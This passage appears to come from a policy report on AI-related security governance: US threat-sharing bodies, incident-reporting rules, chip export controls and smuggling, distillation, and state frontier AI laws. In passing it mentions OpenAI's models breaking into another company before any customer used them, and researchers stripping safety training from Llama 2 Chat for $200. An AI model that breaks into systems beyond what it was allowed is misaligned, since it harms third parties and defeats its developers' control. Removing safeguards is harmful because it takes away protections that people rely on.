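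The Homeland Security Department's inspector general has audited the system several times. A 2022 report covered 2019 and 2020. CISA said that in that period the number of participants from outside the federal government rose by 13% and the number of indicators by more than 162%, but it couldn't verify the second figure. Federal and private users told the auditors that most indicators came with too little context to act on. A user might receive a server's address without learning who was using it, against whom, or whether the danger had passed.

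The next audit, published in 2024, found that the growth had reversed. Between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The auditors traced much of the drop in indicators to one federal agency, which had stopped using the system because of security concerns. They also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data.

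Neither the earlier rise in the count nor the 93% fall proves that defenders became more or less safe. The security researcher David Bianco explained part of the reason in 2013, when he ranked indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. An attacker can alter a file's fingerprint almost instantly and a server address fairly easily, but changing a whole method of attack may take months of work. Computers can exchange millions of fingerprints and addresses, but a person usually has to explain a method, and ISACs employ people to do that.

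A more useful audit would measure how many participants found or blocked an attack because of a shared indicator, and how quickly. This would take more work than counting indicators, because the receiving firms would have to report back.

### The 72-hour rule

The government can also make firms report attacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of March 2022 requires covered organisations to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. If an organisation doesn't report, CISA can demand information from it and ask the courts to enforce the demand.

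None of these duties applies until CISA's final rule takes effect. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* notes that CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. The agency missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* reports that many commenters wanted a narrower rule, clearer terms and a better fit with other federal reporting requirements. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

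Mandatory reports should reduce the free-rider problem, because a firm can't receive warnings while keeping its own incidents quiet. They will also cover organisations that never joined an ISAC. Congress tried to limit the discouraging effect of a legal duty by exempting the reports from freedom of information requests and restricting their use by regulators.

But the rule will not cover most near misses. Under the proposed version, the bank would not have to report an attack that it stopped before it did substantial harm. The 72-hour limit is also a long time for other firms to wait for a warning. Business groups told Congress in November that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed". The limit gives firms time to find out what happened, so the reports are better suited to building a national record of attacks than to warning other firms urgently.

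CISA also needs staff to read the reports and warn others. In 2024 it expected to receive about 210,000 reports through 2033. In early 2026 it was still trying to rebuild a workforce that Cybersecurity Dive described as depleted.

### The end of the advisory council

Government and industry also need to discuss weaknesses that no attacker has yet used. From 2006 they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). US law normally requires a group that gives a federal agency collective advice to meet in public, where few companies would describe an unfixed weakness. CISA (2024) explains that CIPAC was exempt, so its members could meet in private.

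The Homeland Security Department abolished CIPAC in March 2025 with little explanation. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry then stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings. Representatives of several industries said they had stopped discussing some sensitive matters with officials. These reactions are clearer evidence that legal protection matters than anything from the lapses of the 2015 Act, perhaps because nobody knew whether or when CIPAC would be replaced.

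The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on July 1, 2026. It keeps the exemption from public meetings and adds councils for regions, industries that span several sectors, and problems that affect many sectors. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official argues that the councils for problems affecting many sectors matter most, because a flaw in one cloud service can harm hospitals, pipelines and banks together.

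Accounts conflict on whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and quotes security officials from the health and water ISACs who regret the loss. FDD, a research institute, says that the new body keeps the legal protections. CISA mentions no protection from lawsuits or antitrust claims in its description of CIPAC, and warns that the public could still request the council's records. The old council may therefore have offered less legal protection than companies believed. Executives still spoke more freely because they thought it protected them, and ANCHOR-CI doesn't give them the same confidence.

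ANCHOR-CI also removes much of the industry's independence. Under CIPAC, each sector formed and governed its own council, but CISA's director now approves members and can add or remove them. FDD thinks this could help CISA bring the right people together quickly in an emergency. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* warns that the change could make the councils less candid, and notes that the founding notice lacks many of the rules on governance, ethics and records in CIPAC's charter.

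### The states' centre loses its funding

State and local governments had their own sharing centre, the Multi-State ISAC. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, ran it for more than 18,000 members, including cities, school districts and public utilities. CISA paid for much of the work, so members could join free. CISA cut about $10 million of this funding in March 2025 and ended its funding agreement on September 30, the day the 2015 Act first expired. The centre then began charging for membership.

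A large state can probably afford the fee, but a small town with no security staff may leave even though it needs the warnings most. If it left, the other members would also lose its warnings about attacks it was the first to see. Because much of the benefit of one town's membership goes to others, a subsidy makes sense, just as legal protection does.

### An ISAC for AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

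In February 2026 the plan was still an internal memo with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. CISA official Nick Andersen said the government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. A private body also uses the name AI-ISAC, but it is separate from the planned federal centre.

The government did open a different body, Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026. This clearinghouse, run by the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, brings together AI companies, security firms and infrastructure operators to deal with software flaws that AI systems find. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that Gold Eagle's engineers confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent and help to fix them, so that companies don't duplicate work. Its scope is narrower than that of the proposed AI-ISAC,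 which could also warn of AI-written phishing emails, malware that acts on its own and weaknesses in AI models.

Gold Eagle faces the same legal uncertainty as the older bodies. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say the administration has made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 Act's protections. Nylen's *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (2026) reports that the administration was considering whether to update its antitrust guidance on cybersecurity to address AI threats.

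IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing centre, opposes creating a separate centre for AI threats. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. It adds that existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, tailor their advice to each sector and have trusted channels to the government, so officials can share any intelligence about AI attacks now.

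The IT-ISAC would have to compete with a new centre for members and attention, but its argument is persuasive for attacks that merely use AI. A hospital that receives a convincing fake email needs the same warning whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for flaws inside AI models, which developers often see first. Some developers already exchange information about these flaws under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Hospitals and water utilities are not party to it but still need the relevant warnings, which the existing ISACs could pass on if the developers agreed to supply them.

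## AI chips: controlling a concentrated supply chain

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and almost all of them depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. That makes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, a possible chokepoint. The United States has applied export controls at this chokepoint since 2022, mostly to hold back China's military and AI industry. In principle, the same controls could stop a reckless developer anywhere.

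### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and pays another company, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture it. TSMC builds the chip through lithography, printing patterns onto a silicon wafer layer after layer. The printing limits how small the chip's parts can be. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. Factories can make fairly advanced chips with DUV, but they must print some layers in several passes, and each pass costs money and adds a chance of error.

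The finished processor goes into a package with high-speed memory, then into a server in a data centre. Most AI developers rent these chips from a cloud company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) found that several steps in this chain had fewer than three important suppliers.

| Step | Main companies | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
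| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| DUV lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | ASML makes most of them |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between the three |
| Contract manufacturing of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC about 90%, Samsung about 10% (2020) |
| Graphics processors for data centres | Nvidia | Over 90% (2023) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About 63% between the three (mid-2025) |

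Some of these figures are several years old, but TSMC's position has not obviously weakened. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including older chips, at about 70% in mid-2025. The figure for Nvidia's share excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC makes those too, so a developer that avoids Nvidia by using them still depends on TSMC and ASML.

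### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Tim Hwang drew attention to hardware in 2018, and Sastry and colleagues later made the first full case for governing AI through compute. Compute has four properties that make it easier to control than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI development also needs.

Computing power is detectable because large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Computing power is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. Its production is concentrated in the few companies in the table.

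Published algorithms have none of these advantages. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed, because anyone who had the paper could copy it. Skilled people are hard to measure, and governments in free countries rightly have limited power over where they work and what they think about.

According to Sastry and colleagues, a government can use control of compute in three ways. It can see who is able to build advanced AI, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. It can direct chips towards projects it considers beneficial. It can also enforce rules by withholding chips from developers that break them. Most computer users would not notice these controls, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

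The paper also describes what compute controls miss. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4, so a dangerous specialised model might need too little for a regulator to notice. Running or modifying a finished model takes even less. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with a single chip and $200. Compute controls therefore suit the training of the most capable general models but do little about what people do with a model once it is public.

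### US export controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, introduced the first broad restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment for making them (BIS, 2023). It revised the rules a year later, partly because Nvidia had designed a chip, the H800, to fall just inside the 2022 limits. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Congress had a similar problem with drug precursors, because producers switched to whatever the latest law left out.

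In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

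President Trump then loosened the controls on sales to China. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to sell Nvidia's H200 there. Since then it has considered applications case by case, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026):

- The chip's "total processing performance", a measure of calculating speed, must be below 21,000. The H200 scores about 16,000.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
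- Sales to China must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that a banned company can't use the chips remotely.

The 50% limit is meant to preserve an American lead in computing power, but it still allows large exports to China. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to ship half a million to China.

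Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing then restricted imports because it wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

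On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In early December, a Chinese company could still legally buy an H200 if Washington licensed the sale and Beijing allowed the import, but Nvidia was no longer supplying any.

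### Smuggled chips and rented chips

An H100 can cost more than $25,000 and is small enough to carry by hand, which makes it attractive to smugglers. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They accused others in the network of replacing Nvidia's labels with labels from an invented company. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because authorities can count only the shipments they catch.

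The best-known current case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US authorities are investigating for export violations. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the affair has revealed more about the extent of smuggling through Singapore.

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).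 The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Data centres that were already providing this much compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and chip suppliers to obtain records of those checks. If a data centre can't or won't provide the records, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a restricted customer.

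The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. These chips would be of limited use for training one large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly, but they could work well for running many copies of a finished model.

BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. The new rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect will depend largely on how often it refuses them. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity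 use.

### The MATCH Act

Controls on finished chips matter less if China can make its own, and to make them it needs lithography machines. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and has restricted sales of the company's best DUV machines since 2023. Members of Congress from both parties think these controls leave too much out, and in April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would test whether the United States can close a chokepoint that lies mostly in other countries.

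Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main controls in the bill. The first would ban exports of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, to anyone in China. The second would normally deny five Chinese chip companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei) and all their affiliates licences for other equipment, spare parts and technical support. At present officials have to assess each affiliate separately, and the bill's supporters say companies buy machines for an older factory and then move them to a more advanced one (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)).

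The bill would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version allows up to 90 more. If they don't comply, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' products through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. ASML is exposed to this rule partly because a subsidiary in California makes its light sources.

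Restricting maintenance may matter more than restricting new sales, because a lithography machine needs regular repairs, parts and software updates. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still do so. American companies would therefore benefit commercially if their rivals faced the same restriction, although the MATCH Act would also reduce their own sales in China.

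The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. A spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing in November that the Dutch were working to block the bill. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop it. ASML has a lot to lose, since China accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025 and should account for about 20% in 2026. Reiners adds that Beijing might retaliate against the Netherlands, and that European governments don't share Washington's interest in weakening Chinese AI. Europe even benefits from Chinese competition with American AI companies.

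The bill looked unlikely to pass until November. Then reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman connected with Megaspeed whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the spying allegation. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put the MATCH Act and two related bills into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

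| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking equipment for China and press allies to do the same |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and limit remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |

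The negotiators softened the MATCH Act's most important clause. An earlier version would have banned foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised bill would let them do so with US permission. ChinaTalk's analysis stresses that a statute would stop future presidents from abandoning the controls, but Reiners points out that the White House would still decide how strictly to apply them. The change makes Reiners's point more important, because a president who wanted good relations with Beijing could grant the licences.

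Nvidia and other companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The week that the three bills passed this stage, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking software. Nvidia had led a successful lobbying campaign against another chip bill a year earlier, so its technical objections deserve some scepticism.

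### What China can already make

China has spent several years preparing for tighter controls. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and by one estimate its factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to the Hindustan Times. Some of those machines make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers worked as well as it did partly because it was a surprise, while a bill that Congress debates for eight months, followed by five to eight months of negotiation, gives buyers time to stock up on equipment that is still available.

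Using these machines for advanced chips is expensive. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. A factory therefore has to process twice as many wafers for the same number of good chips, and each wafer takes longer because of the extra printing passes. An analyst at the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their designs any further with the tools they have.

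This is good evidence that the equipment controls have held back Chinese chipmakers. EUV has no known substitute in commercial production, and no one has reported a smuggled EUV machine in use. In the c × d × (1 − s) model, c is currently close to 1 and s is close to 0 for EUV. The same is no longer true of DUV, because the machines already in China are subject to the chokepoint again only when they need servicing.

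There is also some evidence that the chip ban has held back Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies also spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on chips two generations behind Nvidia's best, which they probably would not have done if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

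DeepSeek is also the favourite example of people who think the controls have failed. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, and the result came close to the best American models of the time. But the H800 was nearly as good as the chip it replaced, so the episode is stronger evidence that the 2022 rule set its limit badly than that a well-drawn limit would fail.

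The stronger objection is that export controls create the competitors they are meant to prevent. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of China's spending on chipmaking tools has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. ASML's finance chief argues that the MATCH Act would speed up this growth. Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. If ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, a Chinese rival could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

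China was already pursuing independence in chips before October 2022, so the controls can't explain all of that growth. Beijing has also held back H200s that Washington was willing to let it buy. That weakens the argument that more American sales would keep China dependent, since the Chinese government is protecting its own chipmakers either way. The argument may still hold for equipment, because Beijing has not turned away ASML's machines. There is no similar country with full access to compare China with, so estimates of the controls' overall effect rest largely on judgement. They have probably set China back several years in manufacturing the best chips, while giving it a stronger reason to catch up.

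The MATCH Act would also have drawbacks outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type common in cars and household electronics. It makes them with DUV machines, so a ban would stop it from expanding production and could raise prices for everyone.

### How long a compute advantage lasts

Even a control that nobody evades becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many AI tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. They then used the scale to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports their estimate as about a sixfold improvement a year.

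The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a control leaves a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute. The rival can match what the leader can do today once better algorithms have cut the compute required to a tenth. At sixfold a year, that takes t years, where 6^t = 10:

t = ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.30 / 1.79 ≈ 1.3 years

This assumes that the rival benefits from new algorithms as quickly as the leader does, whether by inventing, reading about or stealing them. It also assumes that the rival's supply of compute stays fixed, with nothing added by smuggling or renting, and that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. Changing some of these assumptions would change the answer.

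| What improves each year | Combined rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only, at an older estimate of threefold | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Algorithms only, at sixfold | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Algorithms at threefold, plus cheaper chips and more spending | about 10× | 1.0 year |
| Algorithms at sixfold, plus cheaper chips and more spending | about 22× | 0.7 years |

The older estimate appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The last two rows use the annual growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, which are 1.5-fold for compute per dollar and 2.5-fold for spending on chips. They also depend on the assumption that the rival's compute grows as fast as everyone else's and stays at a tenth of the leader's.

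Fixed thresholds become less effective for the same reason. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figures for the speed of an H100 and the compute behind GPT-4, repeating GPT-4's original training on the 750 chips in the remote-access rule would have taken almost three years. After two years of algorithms improving sixfold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a month. To keep restricting the same capabilities, BIS will have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction will cover more data centres with harmless customers.

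Whether a delay of about a year is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to prevent someone from using AI to design a pathogen, the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, and the control only gives time to prepare defences such as DNA screening. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, the advantage can last much longer. The rival reaches the leader's earlier level after 1.3 years, but the leader uses the new algorithms too, and with ten times the compute it can train a better model than the rival at every point.

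A developer with more chips might even extend its lead. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a developer with fewer chips probably discovers fewer improvements. It can also run fewer copies of its models, which matters more as AI systems take over research work. But the lead would matter less if extra compute stopped producing much better models, or if the leader's discoveries leaked quickly.

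### Distillation

A developer short of compute can also use distillation, in which it sends a competitor's stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Learning from worked solutions takes far less compute than finding them by trial and error.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to train much smaller models. One of these solved 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but the method works on anyone's. That month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that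 its training data from the web probably included AI-generated text.

Distillation undermines the calculation above, because a rival with a tenth of the compute may not need to repeat the leader's training. In the c × d × (1 − s) model, it is a form of rerouting that customs officers could not detect. But the copy usually performs worse than the original, especially on tasks the questions didn't cover, and a developer that relies on copying has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model first. Distillation is therefore better for staying close behind the leader than for overtaking it.

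Anyone can distil an open-weight model on their own computers. With a closed model, every question goes through the company that runs it, which can look for customers asking suspiciously large numbers of systematic questions and close their accounts. Like the banks that served spam shops, the developer is a gatekeeper whose customers can lose one account and open another under a different name. Export controls on chips do not help developers detect or stop distillation through their services.

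## Laws aimed at frontier AI developers

Several legislatures have now regulated AI developers directly, whereas export controls affect them indirectly, by limiting the chips they can buy. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), only five to ten companies in the United States build the most advanced AI systems, and each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A rule for those companies can affect everyone who uses their models.

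AI developers differ from the gatekeepers Kraakman had in mind, accountants and lawyers who could stop somebody else's fraud. A developer can similarly turn away a dangerous customer, but its own models can also do harm before it has sold them to anyone, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and Illinois largely copied California's approach. 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need about four months to perform that many operations.

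SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets two tiers of requirements. Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model must publish a short report with each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in each model report, and send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only these larger developers face fines.

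New York first defined its top tier of developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The same amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. Revenue is easy to check but an odd measure of danger, because a research company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a very powerful model and stay in the lower tier.

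The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties. Developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply.

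| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | Follows California | 10^25 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main documents | Public framework and model reports | Public safety protocols and model reports | Public model reports, and frameworks from 2028 | Framework and model reports, mostly for the EU's AI Office |
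| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Compulsory outside checks | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

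For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. A company that size would probably worry more about the publicity, or about what its employees might disclose under California's whistleblower protections. New York's final version left out both whistleblower protections and audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But a new office in New York can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the state may be able to adapt without waiting for the legislature.

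None of the three states tells developers how safe a model has to be. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for failing to follow it. This resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, in which members set their own targets, except that a state attorney general can go to court to enforce the framework.

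Such a law also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). State officials would not say whether they were investigating.

Illinois has gone furthest in checking developers' claims, by requiring a yearly audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference from the other two states. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer hires the auditor and must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its public documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements.

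Auditing developers against their own frameworks should make it harder for them to publish a framework and ignore it. But Responsible Care's outside auditors also judged companies against goals the companies had chosen, and the audits had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. Illinois can fine a developer, which the chemical industry's association couldn't do, but a developer that follows a weak framework will still pass its audit.

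### Companies, models or uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using a model's training compute to decide which companies a law covers. They argue that coverage should depend on characteristics of the company itself, such as whether it spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, since their products change too quickly for a statute to list.

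Their best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. That same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill with a 10^26 threshold. Many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to be much larger than GPT-4. Instead, the company taught o1 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

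A model like o1 also performs better when it uses more computing power to answer a question. That computing happens after training, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't count it.

Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier point. They also ask whether, if one model discovers a more efficient design and the company uses it to train a second model, the first model's compute should count toward the second's. Legislators could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and a developer just above the threshold would have a reason to argue for the method that gives the lowest count.

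Regulating companies also lets the law deal directly with dangers that aren't tied to any particular model. For example, a thief might steal a company's research secrets, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep its experiments under control.

Other people would rather regulate uses of AI. They argue that developers should be free to experiment, and that the law should apply when someone uses AI in hiring, lending or medicine. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a neutral guide for legislators, gives a reason for this view by comparing a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds with it. A hospital knows its patients and can test a diagnostic tool on them, while the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model. Laws on uses also cover people who run models on their own computers, where the developer can't supervise them.

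Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that laws on uses can cost developers as much as laws on models, or more, because businesses that face expensive paperwork will buy less AI. Their case is strong for catastrophic risks but much weaker for ordinary ones. When OpenAI's models broke into another company, no customer was using them, so a law about uses would hardly have applied. An employer using a biased hiring tool, however, is better placed than the developer to notice who gets rejected. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws on models and uses still have a place, and they leave narrow systems such as face recognition out of their proposal.

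Their proposal still requires deciding which companies and models the law covers. A company could split its research among affiliates to stay below a spending threshold, though SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue together. Once the law covers a company, somebody still has to decide which of its models need a report.

### Testing the 10^26 threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

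Whether this is a fatal problem for the state laws depends on what each one counts. California's SB 53 counts the first stage of training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. McCandlish clarified that Kaplan's figure also includes those later stages, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, so comparing it with SB 53 is roughly fair.

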